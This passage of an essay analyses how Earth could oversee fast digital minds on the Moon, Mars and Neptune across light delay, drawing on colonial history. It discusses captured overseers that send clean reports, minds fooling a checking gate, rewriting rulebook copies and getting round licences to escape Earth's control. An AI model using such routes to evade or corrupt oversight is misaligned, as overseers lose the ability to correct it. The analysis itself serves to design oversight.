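In an example from Barma and colleagues, the satellite's AI asks to search pictures for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The search takes 0.52 watts. The solar panels are producing 4.20 watts and other systems are using 3.70, so the search would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short. Glass Box flags the request and postpones it for six minutes, by which time, they write, the satellite will be back in sunlight. That looks like a mistake, because the shadow usually lasts about half an hour at this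 height. Six minutes later the satellite would be in darkness with no solar power. The program would presumably have refused again, but working through the example should have exposed the error.

Nobody has yet shown Glass Box working on a satellite. Barma and colleagues report that two standard model-checking programs verified the seven rules against the six conditions, but they acknowledge that all their results are design and analysis for one satellite, with conditions fixed in advance. They also prove that the time needed for a check grows with the number of conditions and doesn't depend on the size of the AI. An overseer of digital minds could use this result, because it means a gate can check a proposed act without understanding the mind that proposed it. Checking whether a copy freely agreed to an experiment would be harder, though. Consent isn't a number that a sensor can read, as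 a battery's charge is, and the minds running the experiment might well want to fool the gate, which the satellite's AI isn't trying to do.

### Who watches the local overseer

The on-site overseer is also a fast mind, or at least a fast machine, far from Earth, and it has power over others. Earth observes it with the same delay as it observes the other minds there. If the overseer on Mars begins to abuse its position just after sending a report, and Earth takes a day to decide, the abuse goes on for 2.8 subjective years before an order can arrive. If Earth sends a second overseer to watch the first, it has the same problem overseeing the second.

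Delegation can still be worth it, because the overseer may go wrong much more slowly than the population. With the delay in this example, Earth can correct a deviation that takes more than about two subjective years to double. An honest official's decline into corruption might take decades, so Earth could notice it and send a replacement in time.

Sandberg describes human government as similarly layered, with slow constitutions under faster laws, policies and fashions. He thinks that people lose meaningful control when the layers become disconnected. The local overseer is the middle layer here, and it has to think as fast as the minds while changing hardly any faster than Earth. Restarting it every subjective month keeps its changes that slow but erases its memory. An overseer that learns from the population at full speed will probably change along with it.

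Several overseers are safer than one if they are really different. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being corrupted within one response time, and any decision needs two out of three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least two are corrupted is 0.7%. If they are copies of one mind, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade them all, and the chance stays close to 5%. An emulated person, an AI from another developer and a simple gate like Glass Box would be better than three copies of the best candidate.

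A captured overseer sends the same clean reports as a perfect one, so Earth can't tell them apart by their reports alone. Earth could check the centre's heat and sample its log. It could also plant breaches by giving the launcher sealed instructions to start extra minds at unpredictable times, then check whether the overseer reports them. This would expose a lazy overseer but do little against a conspirator, who knows which breaches belong to its friends and can report all the others.

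The safest course is to give the overseer little to sell. It should be able to pause minds, slow them down and refuse requests, but it shouldn't be able to renew licences or amend the rules, and a listed act should need a signature from Earth as well as its own. It could then harm the minds by being too strict, or harm Earth's interests by looking away, but it couldn't grant anyone more computing than Earth had already allowed. (Whether a population under such a governor is in practice independent is a separate question.)

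### Rules fixed before departure

Earth could also settle the rules in advance and build them into the machines. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can generally do what people can, would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of almost any set of values perfectly. They claim it would also become feasible to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In their view, this would overcome the usual objection that nothing written lasts because records decay and later generations reinterpret them.

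The preservation half of the argument rests on redundancy and error correction. A computer keeps several copies of the rules, compares them regularly, and wherever they differ restores the version held by the majority. For n copies (n odd), if each bit has a small chance p of flipping between comparisons, the chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit is roughly

C(n, (n+1)/2) × p^((n+1)/2)

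where C counts the ways to choose which copies fail. For one common type of memory, Barma and colleagues put the rate at which radiation flips a bit in low Earth orbit at about one in 100,000 per day. Take a rulebook of 100 million bits, or about two million words, and compare the copies once a day. With three copies, a wrong bit gets through about once a month. With five it takes about 2,700 years, and with nine about two trillion years.

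These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A fire or a faulty update could damage all nine at once, so the copies should be far apart and under different owners. Someone also has to apply the rules, and Finnveden and colleagues rely on an AI official for this. Because the official is software, the centre could keep several copies of it too and restore it whenever it began to differ from the original, whereas human judges die and their successors read the law differently.

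They claim only that this is technically possible, and they allow that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could still break such an institution. Intelligent opposition matters a great deal on Mars. Nine copies protect a rulebook against radiation, but minds that dislike the rules could spend a thousand subjective years per calendar year looking for a way to change five of the copies.

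Even if error correction preserves the rules, it will also preserve any mistakes in them. Suppose the rules limit each mind to 500 million cycles a second, because the people who wrote them accepted Hanson's figure of 500,000 cycles per second of human thought and wanted a speedup of 1,000. If Henson's figure of 200 is right instead, the minds could run at 2.5 million times human speed without breaking the rules, for as long as the rules lasted. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* says such permanence could be used to prevent dictatorship or guarantee basic rights, but warns that a hasty lock-in could leave a huge world dysfunctional for good.

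Local overseers will also face cases nobody foresaw, such as whether a copy and its original count as one mind or two after the copy merges its memories back. Sandberg describes a "policy vacuum", in which somebody has to act but no policy exists. Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer in which a capable AI applies a detailed statement of values to situations its writers never considered. But an AI official that is repeatedly restored to its original state will know less and less about the society it judges, and one that keeps learning may stop being the official Earth chose. Starting a fresh copy for each case and letting it study the facts before deciding would avoid both problems, though its rulings would still accumulate as precedents that would gradually shift the law.

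The drift could be quick. Amendments and court rulings have greatly changed how the United States constitution works since it took effect in 1789. Minds at a speedup of 1,000 would live through the same span in under three months. Earth could keep the power to amend the rules by signed order, which would let it correct mistakes but would also let anyone who stole the signing keys rewrite all the rules.

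Damage to the rulebook's text is easy to detect because a hash sent to Earth would no longer match, but this check can't detect a badly chosen rule. The centre would keep reporting that the minds were in compliance, and the only sign of trouble would be that the minds, or the people on Earth, were worse off than anyone intended. Inspectors should therefore also ask the minds how they are doing, because compliance checks don't measure that.

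### The Moon, Mars and Neptune

The next table shows the four choices for the three places, with both planets at their farthest from Earth and a working link. The subjective times are for a speedup of 1,000.

| Choice | Moon | Mars | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit for a response within one subjective year, if Earth needs a day | 365 | 354 | 269 |
| The same, if Earth needs an hour | 8,800 | 5,000 | 910 |
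| Waiting period if Earth needs a day | 24 hours (2.7 subjective years) | 24.7 hours (2.8 subjective years) | 32.6 hours (3.7 subjective years) |
| Time an on-site overseer saves over an equally fast one on Earth | 43 subjective minutes | 31 subjective days | 359 subjective days |
| Time for an amendment to fixed rules to arrive | 21 subjective minutes | 15 subjective days | 179 subjective days |

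A local overseer on the Moon would help so little that the money is better spent on a fast overseer on Earth, where engineers can inspect and repair it. With its help, people on Earth could let minds on the Moon run fast and still answer them in time. The rules could also be amended as often as needed, so there is no need to fix many of them in advance.

Mars needs an overseer on the spot, because a month is too long to wait for a decision about a breach that spreads in minutes. Earth can still make the slower decisions, such as those on licences, amendments and consent to listed acts. A speed limit makes most sense on Mars as a temporary measure, while Earth finds out how well the local overseer does the job. The owners would lose two-thirds of their fastest work for a few years, but raising a limit later is much easier than imposing one on a population that has never had one.

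A faster committee on Earth would help far less at Neptune than on Mars. Cutting its decision time from a day to an hour would raise the permitted speed 14-fold on Mars but only about threefold at Neptune. A mind at Neptune with a speedup above about 1,000 would wait more than a subjective year for an answer from Earth, however fast the overseer there. Minds running that fast would have to settle almost everything urgent with local overseers and the rules they had brought with them.

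## Judging whether a distant population governs itself

A population governs itself in fact if it has the last word on what runs and what rules apply, whatever its legal status. Minds near Neptune could settle almost everything urgent among themselves and still follow Earth's rules for centuries. They could also drop those rules and keep sending the same reports for years.

In March 1775 the British politician Edmund Burke told the House of Commons that some American colonies had formed their own governments without a revolution or even an election (*The speech of Edmund Burke, Esq; on moving his resolutions for conciliation*). Lord Dunmore, a royal governor, had reported that people obeyed the new government far better than they had ever obeyed the old one. "Obedience is what makes Government", Burke said, whatever its official title. An overseer of digital minds needs to find out whom they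 obey, and four questions would help.

### Four questions

Whether a distant population governs itself depends partly on who has the final say over which minds run. The best evidence is the outcome of the latest disagreement, such as one in which Earth wanted a mind halted and the operators wanted it running. Licences that expire can give Earth the final say, but they mostly let it forbid things. Earth might be able to halt all 10,000 minds in a centre on Mars and still have no influence over what they teach one another or whom they follow.

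One way to judge whether a distant population governs itself is to ask what it would lose by refusing an order from Earth. Earth might respond by withholding part of the population's next computation budget or a shipment of chips. If the population expects to gain more than that by refusing, it can treat Earth's order as a request.

An assessment should estimate how long the population could survive if Earth cut it off. Minds whose chips need licences from Earth might last less than a subjective year, whereas minds that need only spare parts from Earth might last decades of clock time.

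One test is whether the population settles its own disputes. An overseer could count how many reach Earth, such as quarrels between two minds over who owns a machine or whether a copy agreed to an experiment. Withdrawing a service punishes only people who need it. Parliament abolished the government of Massachusetts, believing that the prospect of anarchy would make the province submit at once. Burke reported that anarchy was instead "found tolerable", and that the province had gone nearly a year without a governor, council or judges, in fairly good health.

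A population that can settle its own disputes, survive alone, and refuse orders without losing much would probably win a serious quarrel with Earth. Settling disputes isn't enough to make it self-governing, since a city can do that and remain part of a country. A population that has always obeyed is hard to judge, because it may never have wanted anything that Earth forbade. The overseer could occasionally send a harmless but unwelcome order, such as a week's pause in copying, and see whether the population obeys.

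Anyone judging whether a distant population governs itself also has to ask each question twice, once about the minds and once about whoever controls the machines they run on. If a company's managers on Mars can ignore Earth but the minds can't ignore the managers, only the managers govern themselves.

### The argument that distance decides

Jacob Cannell thought fast minds would split into separate societies because news would travel too slowly between them. Every group keeps developing new ideas and changing its beliefs a little. Groups change together if news spreads quickly, but if each group changes faster than news can travel, customs drift apart and dialects become separate languages.

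He measured this by dividing the delay of a message by the shortest step in the brain's work, about a thousandth of a second. For early humans, who sent messengers across a continent, the ratio was more than a billion. For people talking across the world today it is a few hundred, and he thought cultures had recently begun to merge again. Minds sped up 1,000 times have steps 1,000 times shorter, so their ratio for a message to Earth and back is 2.6 million from the Moon, 1.7 billion from Mars and 30 billion from Neptune. By this measure, minds on Mars would be about as cut off from Earth as early humans were from the far side of their continent.

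Cannell expected world governments to be unlikely or impossible as the ratio approached 100 billion. Minds at Neptune would reach that ratio at a speedup of about 3,300, and minds on Mars at about 59,000. These thresholds are rough, since his ratio of 100 million for the Roman Empire would mean that a message crossed it in about 28 hours.

One of Cannell's readers pointed out that a link with a long delay can still carry a lot of data. Minds on Mars could receive every book and film that Earth produced, about 14 minutes late, and a shared literature helps people keep understanding one another. But at a speedup of 1,000, each day's output from Earth would have to last them nearly three years, so they would write most of what they read. According to Cannell, the Indo-European languages took five or six thousand years to grow apart, and these minds would experience that much time in five or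 six calendar years.

Much of this drift comes from the minds' speed rather than their distance from Earth. Minds running at the same speed in a building in London would also experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Distance matters more if Earth has fast minds of its own, which could keep up with those on Mars if they were closer.

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson doubted that a single polity could wait two thousand years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit. At his speedup of a million, the wait would actually be 63 years. At a speedup of 1,000, it would be 23 days, and countries have held together with much slower mail. Henson mentioned Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years, and the Roman Empire, which he thought broke up partly because its communications failed. He wasn't sure how far such examples would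 apply to uploaded people.

A population with strange customs might continue to obey Earth. Empires ruled many peoples whose languages their officials couldn't speak, and for most of history they did it by letter.

### Rule by ship's mail

An exchange of letters between Spain and its officials overseas took one to two years, according to John Leddy Phelan (2018) in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, a translation of a 1960 article. Mail to India was about as slow. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* gives an average of 117 days for East India Company voyages from London to Bombay. Ships also waited months in port for the right winds, according to Headrick (2010) in *A Double-Edged Sword*, so a reply took a year and sometimes two. Burke said only that "months pass" between an order to America and its execution, so the next table assumes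 100 days for an exchange across the Atlantic.

The last three columns give the speedup at which light delay alone would make digital minds wait as long, in subjective time.

| Link | Wait for an answer | Moon | Mars, average | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and its colonies, slowest letters | 2 years | 25 million | 37,000 | 2,100 |
| London and India under sail | 1 year | 12 million | 18,500 | 1,050 |
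| London and India by steamship | 6 months | 6.1 million | 9,200 | 530 |
| London and America, 1775 (assumed) | 100 days | 3.4 million | 5,100 | 290 |
| London and India by overland telegraph, 1865 | 13 days | 430,000 | 640 | 37 |
| London and India by undersea cable, 1870 | 12 hours | 17,000 | 25 | 1.4 |

At a speedup of 1,000, minds at Neptune would hear from Earth about as often as officials in India heard from London when mail went by sailing ship. Minds on Mars would wait 20 days for an answer. That falls between the reply times of the two overland telegraph lines of the 1860s, the slower of which ran through Russia and Persia and took 17 days each way. Minds on the Moon would have a better link than the first cable to India.

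Burke named distance as the last of six causes of American resistance. He thought it hardly less powerful than the rest because nobody could remove it, and because "the want of a speedy explanation of a single point" could defeat a whole system. The other causes included the colonists' elected assemblies and their knowledge of the law. He had heard that booksellers sold nearly as many copies of Blackstone's *Commentaries*, a popular guide to English law, in America as in England.

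General Gage, who governed Massachusetts, complained that everyone there was a lawyer or a smatterer in law. According to the editor's notes to Burke's speech on Econlib, Gage had forbidden anyone to call a town meeting after 1 August 1774. Townspeople met anyway, arguing that they were only continuing a meeting they had adjourned earlier. Gage replied that by such means they could keep a meeting alive for ten years. Overseers who write rules for fast minds should expect them to look for similar loopholes. Minds on Mars with a speedup of 1,000 would have 20 days of their own time to do so before Earth could answer their first question about an order.

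Distance can't have been the whole reason thirteen colonies declared independence in 1776, because Britain kept Nova Scotia and its Caribbean islands, which lay across the same ocean. The editor on Econlib also thought that Burke had generalised from two weak empires, Turkey and Spain, when he said that all large empires lose force at their edges. The editor wrote that English government was as strong on the Ganges as on the Thames, but he was writing after the American Civil War, when a telegraph line ran to India.

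Spain is the better test, because it ruled by sail for about three centuries and, in Phelan's view, without relying heavily on soldiers. This was possible partly because its officials had a lawful way to refuse orders. An official whose orders would cause injustice or unrest could reply *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not comply". This accepted the king's authority but suspended the order, on the theory that a well-informed king would never have given it. The official then had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies, which ran the colonies from Spain. The Council could repeat or change the order, and the official could suspend it again, but officials who misjudged the Council's patience lost their posts or went to prison.

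In Mexico, an epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a huge number of indigenous people, and the survivors could barely feed the towns. The king ordered large cuts in their forced labour in 1601 and again in 1609. The viceroys and judges in Mexico feared famine in the cities, so they acknowledged the king's authority but did not carry out his orders.

A review on the history site Not Even Past rejects the popular idea that the phrase showed contempt for the law. Gloël and Morong Reyes (2025) describe how people in many parts of the monarchy resisted orders by appealing to a king who was far away and misinformed. People who made this appeal still treated the king as the source of justice. Cañeque quotes the jurist Solórzano, who held that subjects must obey a viceroy even when he exceeded his instructions, though the king might punish the viceroy later.

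The Council also had ways to check on its officials. Viceroys, judges, bishops and treasury officers each wrote to it separately and often quarrelled, so it heard several versions of events. A judge publicly reviewed almost every official's conduct at the end of his term, and the Council could order a secret inspection at any time. One viceroy of Peru compared these reviews to gusts of wind that raise dust in the street and make everyone cover their heads. Phelan takes them more seriously, because no official could forget that they might come. By the four questions, the colonies did not govern themselves, because the Council kept final authority over its officials even when they had the final say on particular orders for years at a time.

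This flexibility had victims. In 1682 the high court in Manila rescinded a royal decree that had freed slaves in the Philippines. According to an account quoted in Far Outliers (2025), the ruling gave people who were already free 15 days to return to their duties or face 100 lashes and a year as a galley rower. King Charles II kept pressing for the slaves' freedom, with little success. An overseer that orders a centre on Mars to stop mistreating copies might, like Charles, depend on people who profit from the mistreatment to carry out the order.

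Until 1858, Britain in effect left the government of India to the East India Company, according to *The Social Shaping of British Communications Networks prior to the First World War* (Hamill, 2010). In 1852 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, complained that public business moved discouragingly slowly. He blamed the distance from London, but also the number of officials and boards and their repeated requests for information.

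News of the Indian uprising of 1857 took 40 days to reach London. Meanwhile, the British in India used new telegraph lines between Indian cities to crush it. Three years earlier, Dalhousie had boasted that a message from Calcutta to Bombay now took less than a day instead of a month. In the first weeks of the uprising, these links between British forces in India mattered far more than London's link to India. The British government then took over from the East India Company and, as Hamill explains, made faster communication with India a priority.

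The undersea cable of 1870 cut message time to six hours, and most telegrams took one or two hours by the end of the century. Headrick argues that the network helped undo the empire, because it carried news to Indians as well as orders to officials. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 inspired Indian nationalists, and reports about Gandhi later brought together people from different regions. India became independent in 1947, when London could reach it faster than ever.

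The speed of mail alone therefore doesn't determine whether a population is independent. Distance did force every capital to rule through officials on the spot. Spain kept its officials loyal partly because most of the senior ones came from Spain and hoped for promotion from a poor post in the Philippines to a rich one in Mexico or Peru. An overseer on Mars would need a comparable reason to care what people on Earth thought.

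### Where the comparison fails

In the empires, people at home and abroad lived at the same pace, so if the Company's directors spent a month over a letter, the officials in Calcutta waited a month longer. Minds on Mars running 1,000 times faster than humans would wait another 2.7 subjective years for each extra day that a committee on Earth took. To get a reply back within a subjective year, as promptly as by sailing ship, the committee would have to decide in about eight hours for Mars and 25 minutes for Neptune.

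In 1775, soldiers travelled as fast as letters because both went by ship. A message now reaches Mars in about 14 minutes, but a spacecraft takes around seven months, which is nearly 600 subjective years for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one. The planets also line up for an efficient launch only every 26 months. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune, and even the Moon is three days away. Earth has no force that could reach Mars or Neptune in time to matter, apart from whatever it has built into the machines beforehand.

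Colonists also died, and their grandchildren had never seen England. Digital minds may not die, so the minds that agreed to the rules might still be running a thousand subjective years later. Their promises could therefore last longer than any treaty between human generations. Earth could also face the same stubborn opponents indefinitely, whereas human governments can often wait for a difficult leader to retire.

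A population of near-identical copies would lack the rival factions whose complaints kept Spain informed about its colonies. Ten thousand copies of one loyal mind might have nothing to quarrel about, so none would report another to Earth. They would also tend to change their minds together, so Earth might see no warning signs before the whole population became disloyal.

Finally, American colonists could feed themselves, and Burke warned that if the Crown stopped granting land, people would occupy it without a grant. Digital minds can't expand the same way, because they run on chips, which have to be manufactured.

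### What could keep Earth in charge

Control over chips is Earth's most obvious advantage, but as a way of putting pressure on existing minds it is slow. Suppose 5% of the chips in a centre fail each year and Earth sends no more. After t years the share still working is

0.95ᵗ

Under an embargo, half the chips are left after 13.5 years, and 1% after 90 years. At a speedup of 1,000, those 13.5 years last 13,500 subjective years. The minds could share the remaining chips and run more slowly, so nobody would have to stop. An embargo therefore prevents growth immediately but shrinks a population gradually. It is a much more serious threat to minds that want to double their numbers every year than to minds that are content with what they have.

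Because supply ships can reach Mars efficiently only every 26 months, a data centre there would need enough spares to replace about a tenth of its chips between deliveries. If Earth imposed an embargo, the centre could draw on those spares, and the minds would have a reason to build a chip factory, however long that took. Burke thought it foolish to impoverish colonies to keep them obedient, because people too weak to help an empire might still be strong enough to ruin it.

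The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes a faster kind of dependence. It predicts that whoever runs the relays, docking permits, registries and insurance will exercise much of the real authority in space, and it imagines embargoes enforced through expired access keys instead of naval patrols. A settlement's practical citizenship may then depend on whose systems keep it alive. The essay also claims that "Distance, not ideology, ends empires", and that no single capital can govern across light delay in any ordinary sense. These claims are compatible if Earth keeps a veto, since refusing to renew a key takes much less knowledge than running a colony. The history of India, however, counts against the claim that distance ends empires.

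Earth might not need a veto over minds that want to keep the rules. If values could be preserved in the way Finnveden and colleagues describe in *AGI and lock-in*, Earth could send out minds that would stay committed to the agreement. The four questions would then give an odd result, because such minds might be able to refuse any order without consequence, survive alone and run their own courts, and still do what Earth asked. Whether they were governing themselves would depend on whether values that Earth chose for them count as their own.

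Minds on Mars could also slow to human speed, so that they experienced an average wait of only 28 minutes for an answer from Earth. That is tolerable for formal negotiations. A Martian council could run at that speed and deal only with relations with Earth. But the people it represented would live through a thousand years for each year its members experienced, and the members would soon lose touch with them. To avoid this, the whole population would have to slow down together, and any group that refused would get far ahead of the rest.

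People could also settle the terms before anyone left. Deliberation at computer speed would be far quicker than travel between the stars, and each year of delay would lose perhaps a billionth of the value of distant space. Settlers would then have no good reason to leave before negotiations finished, unless the first to arrive could keep what they found. Biological humans, however, might need a decade or more to make up their minds, and an agreement on who ought to rule would not make anyone obey it. The argument also works best for other stars. Companies are already planning computers for the Moon, so there is much less time to reach an agreement there.

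### The test on the Moon, Mars and Neptune

Suppose each place has a centre where the minds have a speedup of 1,000, all the chips came from Earth, and the licences slow the minds down before halting them. Mars and Neptune are at their farthest from Earth, and both also have on-site overseers. The times in the table are subjective and leave out any time Earth takes to react.

| Question | Moon | Mars | Neptune |
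|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on what runs? | Earth | Earth can halt everything, and the on-site overseer decides most cases | The same, but Earth's decision takes much longer to bite |
| How long can it refuse an order before losing speed? | 17 hours | 72 days | 1.1 years |
| How long would it run if Earth stopped the licences? | 11 days | 237 days | 1.1 years |
| Does it settle its own disputes? | Yes, with quick appeals to a fast court on Earth | Yes, with rare appeals | Yes |

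None of these populations governs itself in practice, because each would stop running if Earth refused to renew its licences. The population at Neptune comes closest, since it could ignore Earth for more than a subjective year before it felt any effect, and could use that time to look for a way round the licences.

The result changes if a population makes its own chips or learns to run Earth's chips without licences. Minds on Mars and at Neptune could then refuse orders, survive for thousands of subjective years and run whatever they liked, so by any sensible definition they would govern themselves. Earth's people and machines would still be only three days from the Moon. Lunar minds could defy Earth for those three days, which would be eight subjective years for them, but they could not expect to keep the Moon.

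How long a digital mind waits for an answer from Earth, in its own subjective time, depends on its speed as much as its distance. The longest wait for a reply in the Spanish empire was about two years, which is a reasonable but rough limit for government by correspondence. The next table gives the highest speedup at which Earth could answer within two subjective years.

| Time Earth needs to decide | Moon | Mars, average | Neptune |
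|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 million | 37,000 | 2,100 |
| One hour | 17,500 | 11,900 | 1,900 |
| One day | 730 | 720 | 540 |

Below these speeds, past empires suggest that Earth has a fair chance of ruling through delegates, as long as the delegates still need Earth. Above them, Cannell's and Henson's arguments are stronger, and no recorded empire is a precedent for success. Minds with a speedup of 1,000 are within the limit as far out as Neptune if Earth takes an hour to decide, but beyond it even on the Moon if Earth takes a day. At a speedup of a million, only minds on the Moon are within the limit, and only if Earth decides within a minute.

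### What the law says

Whether a distant population governs itself is clearer in law than in fact. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that keeps a space object on its registry retains jurisdiction and control over the object and its personnel, in space and on other worlds. If the United States registered a computing centre and sent it to Mars, the centre would remain under American jurisdiction. The treaty also forbids states to claim territory in space and makes them responsible for what their companies do there.

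The Outer Space Treaty was written for astronauts and rockets, and its terms fit digital minds badly. A mind might count as one of a data centre's personnel or as part of its equipment, and the difference would decide whether it had any rights. Article VIII covers objects launched into space, so it is much less clear who has jurisdiction over a computer that minds on Mars built from Martian materials. A mind could also change legal systems. If jurisdiction follows the machine, a mind could leave American law by copying itself to a Japanese computer next door, which could take only minutes over a fast link.

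The treaty makes states liable for damage caused by objects they launch, so a government on Earth could owe compensation for the acts of minds that no longer took its orders. That would give it a reason to tighten its control while it could, or to recognise the population's independence and try to transfer the liability.

According to the Space Review essay, "jurisdiction begins to decay with distance", because an order may arrive after the facts have changed. In 1775, Parliament's legal claim to America was strong enough that Burke avoided arguing about it, but Britain recognised American independence eight years later.

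### Whether independence would be legitimate

An overseer may treat self-government as the failure it was appointed to prevent, and Burke gives a reason to doubt its judgment. He said that Parliament had to act as judge in any dispute with the colonies, and that being judge in his own cause frightened him. As far as he knew, mankind had sided against the superior power at least as often as with it. Earth would also be judging its own cause. Its mistakes would do the minds great harm, since one bad rule that lasted a calendar year would govern each of them for a thousand subjective years. People who must live under a rule for that long have a strong claim to a say in it.

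The case for self-government is much stronger for a population's internal affairs than for acts that can harm outsiders, who may also have a claim to a say. A rule about working hours within a centre on Mars affects almost nobody else, but a rule against building weapons, or against sending out ships full of unlicensed minds, protects people on Earth who would have no vote on Mars.

Whether a distant population governs itself also depends on who would rule. The judges in Manila successfully resisted a distant king, and as a result free people were forced back into slavery. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that extreme concentrations of power are likely in isolated colonies with scarce resources. In a computing centre, whoever controlled the machines could slow, copy or pause everyone else. Independence from Earth would then leave a mistreated mind with no authority to appeal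 to.

Elections wouldn't necessarily show that a distant population governs itself. One vote for each mind would favor whichever faction copied itself fastest, and one vote for each original would leave most of the population without a say. Consent is also hard to judge. The children of colonists never promised the king anything, but a copy of a mind that signed the agreement on Earth would remember signing it. Some people would say the promise binds the copy, and others that the copy only remembers someone else's promise. If Earth had designed the minds to enjoy obeying, their agreement would be poor evidence that the rules were fair.

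Freedom to leave is easier to check than consent. A mind that can move to another society isn't completely under its rulers' control. But sending one mind from Mars to Earth by laser would take about a year, and someone on Earth would need to have a machine ready to run it. Minds on Mars would be free to leave in practice only if somebody paid for much faster links.

Earth can keep some powers over a distant population and give up others. Burke thought of an empire as many states under one head, each with its own privileges, and argued that claiming a privilege acknowledges a superior power. A writer in The Space Review similarly thinks that distant settlements will care less about declaring independence than about keeping a meaningful part in decisions across the delay. An agreement could set out in advance which powers Earth would hand over and when, for example once the minds had a government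 they could remove and a working way to leave. The order would matter because Earth could restore a budget or a shipment later, but probably not a licence system that the minds had already dismantled.

Burke warned that if the government treated every claim of liberty as treason, the colonists would conclude that submission was slavery. If Earth treated every objection as rebellion, minds that wanted to change one rule would have as much reason to escape as minds that wanted to abolish them all. Spain's colonial officials had a better option, because they could suspend a royal order while they appealed to the Crown. An agreement with Mars could similarly let the minds suspend an order that protected nobody outside their population, provided they sent their reasons to Earth at once and accepted a final answer within a fixed time. Earth would lose some disputes, but it would learn of them while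 the minds were still willing to argue.
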